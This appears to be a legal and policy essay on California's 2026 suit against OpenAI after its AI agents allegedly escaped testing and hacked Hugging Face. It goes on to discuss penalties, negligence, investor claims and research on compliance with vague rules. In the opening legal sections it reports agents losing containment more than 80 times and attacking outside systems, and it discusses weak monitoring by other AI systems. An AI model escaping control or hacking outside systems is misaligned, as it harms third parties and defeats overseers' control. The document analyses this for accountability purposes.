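The complaint's title page cites two laws. One is a section of California's Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice is fraudulent under this law, the state need only prove that the public was likely to be deceived. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive, or that anyone believed the statements and lost money.

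SB 53 is not on the title page, and neither *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) nor *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions it. It could still be part of the state's argument, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base an unfair competition claim on a breach of almost any other law. If OpenAI's statutory framework required the monitoring that the state says was missing, the same facts might support a claim that OpenAI failed to comply with the framework.

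The Attorney General has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. Under them, he does not have to show that the incident involved a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, or establish which of OpenAI's documents counts as its statutory framework. Courts have also been interpreting unfair competition law for decades, while SB 53 has no case law.

The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. If it instead counted misleading statements made to a million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The second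 approach has some support from a 2022 case, in which a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Because the pause was voluntary, OpenAI could end it when it liked. If a court ordered safeguards, OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt by abandoning them.

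### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or a safe road. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The state must show that the danger is serious enough to count as a substantial interference, that OpenAI's conduct is a substantial cause of it, and that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. It does not need to prove that OpenAI made any statement, true or false.

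The public nuisance claim is the more novel part of the case. Lawyers have tried before to extend public nuisance to dangerous products, with mixed results. California won a judgment against three former makers of lead paint that had promoted it for use in homes, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face is over, so a court has nothing left to abate. The state answers that the testing continues. The 80 incidents are important here, although the number alone does not show how many of them put outsiders at risk.

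*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. The state also disputes that OpenAI has worked constructively, alleging that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

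OpenAI can reasonably complain about fairness because other labs have the same problem, and this may also help it argue that its precautions were normal. But it is a weak answer to the deception claim. If OpenAI told people it had a danger under control when it did not, the statement was misleading even if its rivals faced the same danger.

### Florida, eight more states and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case is mostly about ChatGPT's users. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and give false information. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent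 misrepresentation.

Florida's complaint mixes all three kinds of statement. It quotes OpenAI's website describing safety as "core to our mission", a claim too vague to disprove easily. The complaint is stronger where it cites advertising to parents and advertisements that showed ChatGPT running a farm or advising on health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI may reply that ChatGPT's screen warns users to check important information. That warning helps OpenAI, but courts usually consider the overall impression an advertisement gives, and a person may see the warning only after signing up.

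On 14 October eight more states, six of which had signed the August letter, filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and that Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents.

The eight states say that an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research was one of the things that created a false appearance of safety. This is probably OpenAI's July 2023 promise to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for work on controlling superintelligent AI. The case shows clearly how hard it is to sue over a promise about the future. The four years do not end until July 2027, and missing the target would not prove that OpenAI never meant to reach it. But in May 2024, less than a year after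 the promise, OpenAI broke up the team that was supposed to use the computing power, so the states have reason to ask whether anyone had ever budgeted for it.

The FTC has moved more slowly. It began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over data security and ChatGPT's false statements about people. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, and how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits. These orders were for a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could still be useful evidence later, because the FTC can compare the practices they describe with their advertising.

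### Contracts and the OpenAI memorandum

To enforce a promise as a contract, a claimant must show that the two sides made an agreement with reasonably definite terms, that each gave something in return, and that the company broke the agreement. A claimant who wants damages must also prove a loss. A safety policy on a website usually isn't an agreement, because the company is announcing its plans to the public rather than making a deal with a particular reader. A business customer can avoid this problem by writing the policy into its purchase contract. The contract should name the version of the policy, because otherwise the developer could change the customer's rights by editing a web page.

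People who relied on a promise without a contract can sometimes sue under promissory estoppel, which requires a clear promise, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Some people say they made career decisions because they understood that Anthropic had bound itself to pause. But the company had expressly reserved the right to amend its policy, so a court could easily find it unreasonable to have relied on one version for years.

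OpenAI made a more formal deal with California in October 2025. A nonprofit controlled the company, and OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's Attorney General supervises charities and could have gone to court to stop it. He agreed not to after negotiating a memorandum of understanding. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says he secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose. The main safety terms are:

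- On safety and security, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can hold back a release until the company reduces the risks.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

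Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter citing Politico, calls the agreement binding and says the committee reviews each model. There is a good argument that a court would enforce it, because OpenAI accepted the conditions in exchange for the Attorney General dropping his opposition. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had told it to hold back, he could ask a judge to order compliance. He could also use his general powers over charities, since the nonprofit has its own duty to pursue its mission.

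A user or a rival probably could not enforce the memorandum, because the Attorney General made it on the public's behalf. It also covers who decides and what they must consider, but contains much less about how careful they must be, so a committee that approved a risky model after a brief discussion might have complied. The title page of the November complaint lists no claim under the memorandum. The July incident happened during testing, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented it, though the committee's wider oversight of development might have.

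The memorandum is also limited because it is an agreement and not a court judgment, so the Attorney General would have to sue and prove a breach before OpenAI faced any penalty. A settlement of the present lawsuit could be much stronger if a judge made it an order. For example, Facebook settled FTC charges about its privacy promises and accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken that order, a penalty of a kind the FTC could not have demanded for breaking the original promises.

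### Custom and company policy as evidence of negligence

Someone suing for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss by that failure. Many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so a company whose only loss was the cost of cleaning up after a hack may have a weaker claim than someone who was physically injured.

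A negligence claim does not require proof that the developer made a promise, but promises and industry custom can both help a court decide what reasonable care was. Skipping a test that rivals run counts against a developer, while a developer that follows industry custom can argue that it took reasonable care.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic authority that following industry practice does not by itself prove reasonable care. The case concerned tugboats that had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Judge Learned Hand noted that a radio set was cheap and fairly reliable, and that a long line of barges was very vulnerable to a storm. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

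If OpenAI repeated in a negligence case its remark that every major lab has identified the same challenge, it would be arguing from custom. Johnson reports that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Under *Hooper*, a judge or jury could find this common practice inadequate. The claimant would still need to identify a better precaution that was available at the time and would probably have prevented the harm. This was easier in *Hooper*, where the precaution was a radio that anyone could buy. Here, the claimant might show, for example, that a person checking network traffic every few hours would have noticed the agents on the first day.

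A company's own safety policy is evidence that it had thought of the risk and considered the precaution practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), for instance, California's Supreme Court let a jury consider a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. If a developer promised continuous monitoring and then left a test unwatched for a weekend, a jury could reasonably ask why it hadn't followed its own policy.

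American courts generally do not treat a company's breach of its own rule as negligence in itself. The company may have set itself a higher standard than the law does, and treating every internal rule as a legal duty would punish the firms that set themselves the highest standards. Following its own policy does not automatically clear a company either, because it could then lower its standard of care by writing a weak policy. In practice, a policy is most damaging to a company when it matches industry custom and the company ignored both. The defence is strongest when the claimant can show only that the company missed its own unusually ambitious target.

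### Safety statements to investors

An investor can sue over a misleading safety statement even if the product never hurt anyone. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, the investor must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would care about;
- it knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it;
- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling, which courts often presume if the shares trade on an efficient market; and
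- the investor lost money when the truth came out.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own cases without having to prove reliance or loss. The rule covers private companies that sell shares as well as those listed on a stock exchange, but it does not help users or bystanders.

Courts give companies some latitude for general statements of principle. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the company's chief executive violated its ethics code, because such a code is "inherently aspirational". Courts would probably treat a developer's statement that it values safety the same way.

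The result can change when a company reassures investors about a particular danger while knowing of a problem. After the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Boeing issued a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", which on its own sounds like puffery. According to the SEC, the company already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety issue. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

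Warnings can mislead investors too. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed with a claim that Facebook had warned that users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place. By the same reasoning, a developer that had lost control of its agents dozens of times could face a similar claim if it told investors only that agents "could" escape from a test.

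Promises about future safety work are harder to sue over. A federal safe harbour protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if the statements come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so a developer has to describe its safety plans more carefully in the offering document for that sale than in later documents.

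### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

SB 53 may give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, but general law may discourage them from publishing any safety policy, because deception law doesn't require one. For example, California would have had less to quote from a developer that had never described its test environment.

The history of privacy policies partly supports this objection. From the late 1990s the FTC brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and lawyers responded by writing long, permissive policies that were hard to break. Companies kept publishing them, but partly because laws began to require it. Since 2004, for instance, California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it.

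One reply is that silence protects a company only against claims based on its statements. California's nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, and neither would a negligence claim by an injured person. A developer that deleted its policy would lose evidence of its own care and could still be liable for an accident. This reply is convincing where an accident has caused provable harm, but less so for careless testing that has not yet hurt anyone, which is where safety promises are supposed to be most useful. The nuisance claim might cover such testing, but no court has yet accepted it.

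Companies also make promises because they gain from them. Business customers want to know how an AI agent will behave before they connect it to their accounts, and investors and recruits also ask about safety. A company that gave only vague answers would lose some of them to a rival that gave specific ones. How much this restrains lawyers is uncertain. Customers will press for commitments about the product they are buying, but they have less reason to care how the developer tests models years from release.

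A third reply is that some of the promises that liability discourages are not worth having. The public is better off without a commitment that a company does not expect to keep, since it may lead people to become less vigilant or to oppose regulation. But the law may also deter honest companies that are unsure whether they can keep a promise. The distinction between facts and intentions helps these companies. A developer can say that it aims to have a person review every alarm within an hour, publish how often it succeeds and explain the failures. If the figures were accurate, it would face little risk under deception law.

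Enforcers could reduce the problem further by suing companies that hide broken promises and leaving alone those that promptly disclose missed targets. This would give companies a reason to be candid. California does some of this in its complaint by objecting to OpenAI's alleged concealment as well as to the incidents themselves. However, it also uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against the company, which could discourage other developers from making similar admissions.

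## How uncertainty about a rule's force affects compliance

A company often has to decide whether to follow a rule before any court has said how binding it is. For example, ten months after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for the model. Nobody appears to have measured how AI companies behave when they are unsure how binding a rule is. The closest evidence comes from the UK's COVID-19 lockdown, laboratory experiments on vague rules, and older schemes of industry self-regulation.

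### Law and advice during the UK lockdown

In 2020 the UK's four governments put some lockdown restrictions into law and others only into official guidance. In England, for example, the law required people to have a reasonable excuse, such as exercise, to leave home. It did not limit how often they could exercise, but the guidance told them to do so only once a day. Many people could not tell which restrictions were law, so Finch, Halliday and colleagues (2022), in *Undermining loyalty to legality*, could compare people who faced similar restrictions but had different beliefs about whether these were legally binding.

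The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,158 adults for the study between 8 and 12 June 2020, eleven weeks into the lockdown. The questionnaire listed twelve activities that at least one of the four nations restricted, such as visiting friends indoors or sharing food with another household. For each activity, respondents chose among "legally allowed", "legally allowed but advised against by government", "not legally allowed" and "unclear on this". They also reported how often they had done it since the lockdown began. The researchers counted people as complying only if they had never done the activity and never "bent" the rule against it.

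For all twelve activities, people who thought the law prohibited the activity were more likely to have avoided it than people who thought the government only advised against it. The gap was widest for the rule against going within two metres of someone from another household. About four in five respondents believed this rule was law, although it was only ever advice.

| Activity | Complied, among those who thought it illegal | Complied, among those who thought it only advised against | Odds ratio after controls |
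|---|---|---|---|
| Going within two metres of others | 78% | 48.1% | 2.35 |
| Meeting family or friends indoors | 78.8% | 51.4% | 2.57 |
| Meeting outside in a group of more than six | 93.2% | 77.8% | 2.65 |

The odds ratios in the last column allow for other influences on behaviour, including age, sex, fear of the virus, trust in the government and whether friends would disapprove. If 48.1% of a group comply, the odds are 48.1 to 51.9, or about 0.93. Multiplying those odds by 2.35 gives about 2.18, which means that roughly 69% comply. The article describes such people as "2.35 times more likely to comply", which cannot be literally true of a group that starts at 48.1%, because 2.35 times 48.1% is more than 100%. Without the controls, the odds ratio for the two-metre rule would be about 3.8, so the other influences seem to explain only part of the gap.

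Expecting friends to disapprove of a breach had odds ratios for compliance between 2.1 and 2.8, and believing that a rule was law mattered about as much. Trust in the government had no clear association with compliance.

The survey respondents who were unsure whether a rule was law or advice are the most relevant to a developer with the same doubt. Their estimated odds of complying with the three rules were 1.66, 1.94 and 2.83 times those of people who thought the rule was advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that people treat a doubtful rule more like law than like advice.

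Finch and colleagues also found no significant difference in compliance between people who thought an activity was advised against and people who thought it was simply allowed. They conclude that advice prompted no more compliance than having no rule, but the estimates were too imprecise to support this, and the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

The study has several other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and those who most respect the law may have been the most likely to exaggerate how well they obeyed it. YouGov drew the respondents from its own panel of volunteers. The researchers could not randomly assign beliefs, so some unmeasured trait, such as general caution, might explain both the belief and the behaviour. Behaviour could also have influenced belief. Someone who visited their parents in April might have preferred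 to believe, by June, that the rule had only been advice.

*Law and Compliance during COVID-19* (Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues, 2022), from the same project, reports that people obeyed the rules they thought were law mainly because they were committed to obeying the law in general, believed that breaking lockdown rules was morally wrong, and expected friends to disapprove if they did. The prospect of a police warning or fine mattered only indirectly, because people who expected one also expected more disapproval. *Why the UK Complied with COVID-19 Lockdown Law* (Halliday, Finch and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people think the law in general deserves obedience but make exceptions for particular laws that they think lack moral weight.

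This helps to explain why legal status could matter even though the police rarely punished anyone. One 21-year-old interviewee said that because there was little trust in the government, he was not sure whether to trust its advice, but that a law "would be much stricter". Still, respect for the law did not prevent all breaches. Between late April and June, the share of respondents who complied with every restriction they believed to be law fell from 60% to 54%, and the share who felt they knew exactly what they could and could not do fell from 76% to 50%. Growing confusion may have contributed to the breaches, but so may fatigue.

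### How an announcement changed people's view of others

A law can also change behaviour by showing people what others think. Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2021), in *How laws affect the perception of norms*, studied this with an international online survey that was already running when Boris Johnson announced the UK lockdown on the evening of 23 March 2020. The survey asked people whether they thought others in their country supported measures such as staying at home. The researchers took the change in UK answers after the announcement and subtracted the change in other countries over the same days. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every country, such as growing alarm about the virus. The main analysis used about 94,500 responses.

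After the lockdown announcement, people in the UK became more likely to think that others in the country supported the restrictions. The increase was about 14 percentage points for a general curfew, 13 for closing shops, 7 for avoiding social gatherings and 3 for not shaking hands. People's own opinions barely changed. Before the announcement, they had underestimated how many others supported strict measures, and the lockdown partly corrected this mistake.

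Punishment probably does not explain the result. The police issued fewer than 16,000 fines in the first three months, compared with more than a million in France, yet the time people spent in parks fell by 29 percentage points relative to earlier in the year. The study does not establish that changed beliefs kept people at home, because the data could not link individuals' beliefs to their movements.

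The study also provides unintended evidence about perceived legal status. As a check, the researchers compared only 22 March with 24 March and found nearly the same effects, including a 12-point increase for the curfew. England's lockdown regulations did not come into force until 26 March, so on the 24th people were responding to a televised instruction from the prime minister, which most of them presumably took to be law. The effect may therefore have come as much from the announcement's clarity and prominence as from any legal force.

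The White House accord of September 2026 might have a similar effect if an engineer learned from it that rival companies also take outside audits seriously. But AI companies already watch each other closely, so an announcement would correct fewer mistaken beliefs.

### Experiments on vague rules

Experiments can randomly assign people to a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or a vague standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that the two produced similar compliance when participants knew nothing about how others behaved. Differences appeared once participants had that information, and learning that others broke the law had a much greater effect than learning that they obeyed it. A second study found a similar interaction between vagueness and self-interest.

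In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) tested the same ideas in a game with 1,620 American participants. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. They started with £1 and lost 5p per second. They were told that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, but nobody would punish them for ignoring it. For half of the participants, the light stayed red for 12 seconds and then turned green. For the others, it turned yellow after 9 seconds, which gave them an excuse to leave three seconds early and save 15p.

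With no yellow light, 58% waited for green, compared with 39% when there was one. The yellow light had no effect on the number who drove straight through the red, so it seems to have tempted people who would otherwise have obeyed.

Some participants also saw how an earlier player had behaved. Without a yellow light, compliance fell to 39% when the earlier player left after 9 seconds, the same as with the yellow light alone, and rose only slightly, to 64%, when the earlier player waited for green. Combining a yellow light with a player who left on yellow reduced compliance no further than either did alone. Molleman and colleagues infer that many people obey until they find an excuse, and that one excuse is enough. In a follow-up study, people disapproved less of leaving early when the light was yellow.

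The written rule was the same for everyone and fairly clear, since yellow is easy to tell from green. The experiment therefore shows how people use a grey area around a clear rule, which is a little different from how they interpret a word such as "appropriate". If anything, a word with no fixed meaning should make excuses easier to find. But the sums were tiny, and participants who left early did not have to justify it to a regulator or a colleague.

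Precise instructions can also help people who want to do the right thing but don't know how. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked participants to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether anyone might check the work and penalise the editor. Detailed instructions improved performance in this task, where people needed guidance, although the researchers had expected detail combined with monitoring to produce obedient but worse editing. A safety team that has never tested a model for hacking ability may likewise do better with a list of exercises than with an instruction to test responsibly.

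But stronger wording does not always produce better behaviour. Sheppard and Cushman (2010), in *Evaluating Norms*, gave 213 Harvard law students $10 each and let them share it with a legal charity. Some students read that they "ought" to give, and others that they were "required" to. The instructions asked either for a gift that followed "the strictest moral principles" or for a minimum of $3 or $7. Students who were "required" to give also faced a one-in-ten chance of an audit, and would lose all their money if they failed it.

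| What the instructions asked for | Average gift with "ought" | Average gift with "required" |
|---|---|---|
| A gift that follows strict moral principles | $6.17 | $4.56 |
| At least $3 | $6.05 | $5.03 |
| At least $7 | $6.25 | $6.85 |

When the standard was vague, requiring it seems to have backfired. With the requirement, 28% of students gave nothing, compared with 11% without it. When the standard set a minimum, 29% of the students who were required to meet it gave exactly that amount, compared with 8% of those who only "ought" to. Sheppard and Cushman suggest that the threat of a penalty displaced some students' wish to be generous. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. The word "required" also always came with an audit, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the threat.

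A developer that already does more testing than the law requires might respond in the same way and cut back to a new legal minimum. This is a reason to set a demanding minimum rather than avoid setting one, since the $7 requirement did no worse than the $7 suggestion.

### When vagueness makes a company more careful

None of these experiments found that vagueness made people more careful, but economic theory predicts that it sometimes will. Craswell and Calfee argue in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a company that doesn't know exactly where a legal limit lies may keep well inside it to be safe, or may decide that doing so is too expensive and risk a violation.

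In this hypothetical example, a developer cares only about money. Testing a model costs it $5 million a week, and it is certain to face a penalty if it tests for less time than the law requires. A clear law requires four weeks of testing, while a vague law requires "adequate" testing, which a court is equally likely to interpret as any length from two to six weeks.

| Total cost of a penalty | Testing under the clear law | Testing under the vague law |
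|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | None |
| $25 million | Four weeks | None |
| $40 million | Four weeks | Six weeks |

If the penalty is $25 million, the developer will pay $20 million for testing to satisfy the clear law. Under the vague law, it would have to pay $30 million to be sure of avoiding the penalty, so it does no testing. If the penalty is $40 million, the developer does the full six weeks of testing under the vague law, two more than it would do under the clear law.

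SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below all three penalties in the table, although the total could be higher if a court counted many violations or the publicity was very costly. For the largest developers, the EU's maximum fines are well above all three. The same vague phrase could therefore lead a developer to take care in Europe but not in California. In practice a penalty is never certain, which weakens the incentive to take care in both places.

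### Voluntary programmes in other industries

Lockdown surveys and laboratory games cover individuals, and companies may behave differently because they have owners, lawyers and competitors. The best evidence on how companies treat voluntary rules comes from environmental policy.

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but the programme at first had no outside audits or explicit penalties. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size, industry and how harmful the chemicals were. They found that members tended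 to be dirtier than similar companies, and that joining did not speed up their improvement and by some measures they improved more slowly than non-members.

In a later study of the programme, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

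These results are bad for Responsible Care, but they do not show that every pledge is useless. Companies chose whether to join, and those expecting trouble with regulators may have had the most reason to join. Non-members may also have copied some of the programme's methods, which would make it look less effective than it was. The most likely explanation is still that, with nobody checking, membership improved a company's image whether or not the company cut pollution.

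Short and Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied when companies follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They looked at US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them could receive lower penalties, and the researchers treated taking part as a public commitment to self-regulate. Plants were more likely to improve their compliance afterwards if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

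Inspections helped and threats did not, possibly because regular inspections keep managers' attention on a promise they meant to keep, while a threat attracts promises from companies that only want it to go away. The researchers could not assign inspections or threats at random, so the plants that volunteered without a threat may simply have been better run.

Customers can help check whether companies comply with a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to international management standards. All had the same kind of certification, but how fully they complied depended on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, the sanctions they expected from customers, and their own capabilities.

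### What carries over to AI companies

The lockdown result is the hardest to apply to an AI company as a whole. Members of the public made mistakes about the two-metre rule because they relied on news reports and conversations. A leading developer has lawyers who can check whether a document is binding, so calling advice "law" would not mislead it for long. It is unsure about harder questions, such as what an ambiguous framework requires or whether the EU's AI Act covers a model still in testing.

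The result may apply better to the company's staff. Most engineers are not lawyers, and they may get the company's safety policy, its separate statutory framework and its internal rules as items on the same checklist. Parrillo found that even FDA staff confuse law with guidance. An engineer who thinks an item is a legal requirement may be less willing to skip it under pressure.

The finding about bad examples probably applies to AI developers too, and it may matter more in a small industry. The leading developers can see what the others release and what they publish about it. If one uses a loose phrase to justify skipping a test and nothing happens, the others have an excuse to do the same. Competitor clauses go further and make such an excuse part of a company's own policy. On the other hand, a rule-breaker is much easier to identify among six companies than among 1,620 players, and a company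 has more reputation to lose.

Responsible Care is the closest parallel to the joint pledges, because in both an industry under public pressure promises to supervise itself without penalties. Its record suggests that signing should count for little until someone checks whether companies keep their promises. The scoring of the 2023 White House commitments could not check this, because it measured only what companies disclosed. Researchers could judge the chemical companies only because a federal law had made plants report their toxic emissions every year in a standard form. AI companies publish nothing comparable about their testing or about incidents in which they lose control of agents.

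Based on Short and Toffel's evidence, the most useful recent changes may be those that put outsiders in regular contact with developers, such as METR's access to Anthropic and the AI Office's compliance dialogues. But their study covered many plants with years of inspection records, and an inspector could affect one unusual company quite differently.

### A study that could test this

An experiment inside AI companies could test whether a duty's legal status changes what staff do. Researchers would recruit people who prepare or approve model releases and give them a realistic but invented release file with one safety test incomplete and the launch two days away. Everyone would see the same duty to run the test, but a third would read that state law requires it, a third that it comes from a voluntary policy, and a third that lawyers disagree about whether it is binding. Half of each group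 would see a precise version of the duty and half a vague one. They would then approve the release, delay it or ask for more information, and write a short explanation that their own manager might read.

This would be a better test than asking people what they would do in general, although it would still be a simulation. The McNamara experiment on the ACM's code had only about 50 professionals in each group. The proposed test would need about 90 people in each of its six groups, or 540 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in delays from 50% to 70%. Recruiting that many would be ambitious but perhaps possible, given that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026.

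A second study could use real decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a document covering their statutory duties and a better-known safety policy. An evaluator with inside access could list every checkable promise in both and record, for each new model, whether the company kept it on time. The study would cover few companies, but each has made many promises and releases several models a year. If companies kept the statutory promises more reliably, legal force would be one possible reason.

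Another explanation would be that the companies' lawyers had put only the easy promises in the statutory document. The researchers could reduce this problem by following promises that change status. When New York's framework duty starts in January 2027 and Illinois's a year later, some promises may become legally binding on companies that California's law does not already bind, or be audited for the first time. The researchers could compare how well companies kept these promises before and after the change, using promises that stayed voluntary as a control, much as Galbiati and colleagues used other countries. Companies would have to agree in advance to publication, because otherwise they could suppress an embarrassing result.

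### Is it acceptable to present advice as law?

If people comply more when they think a rule is law, officials have a reason to be vague about its status or even misstate it. This happened during the pandemic. On 30 July 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced on Twitter that from midnight people in parts of northern England "will not be allowed to meet each other indoors". A police force repeated the ban the next day as a list of things that people "must not" do. The regulations that created the ban took effect five days later.

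The best defence of such statements is that they may save lives. If the lockdown association was causal, people who mistakenly believed the two-metre rule was law could have been around 20 percentage points more likely to comply because of that belief. In an epidemic, that could prevent many infections, and few people would suffer much from keeping their distance unnecessarily.

But officials who let people believe that advice is law restrict their freedom without authority from Parliament. The House of Lords Constitution Committee found that the police had in some cases enforced advice as though it were law. Finch and colleagues argue that the public's willingness to obey the law simply because it is law is valuable in a crisis, and that governments risk losing it if people discover that officials have misled them. One man of 57 told the researchers that many people assumed the rules were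 laws and that it took him "a while for that penny to drop".

This objection is plausible, but the study did not test it. It measured beliefs and behaviour at one point in time, and did not track whether people who learned that a rule had only been advice then obeyed real laws less. People might lose only a little trust, or lose it in the government of the day rather than in the law. Even so, officials who mislead people take that risk on the public's behalf, and they may be able to get much of the same effect honestly. Expected disapproval from friends was as closely associated with compliance as legal status was, and many people had underestimated how much others supported the measures. A government could truthfully tell them that most of their neighbours agreed with the advice.

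Finch and colleagues endorse the barrister Tom Hickman's proposed principles for official guidance. Under these principles, guidance should separate law from advice, link to the legal text, describe the law accurately, make clear when a summary is incomplete, mark opinions about what the law means, and never suggest that an instruction is law when it isn't.

The case for being vague about whether a rule is binding is even weaker with AI companies. Their lawyers would soon work out that it wasn't, so officials would gain little compliance, and companies would have a reason to doubt the next document that was binding. The public and the companies' own staff are easier to mislead, as the dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause suggests.
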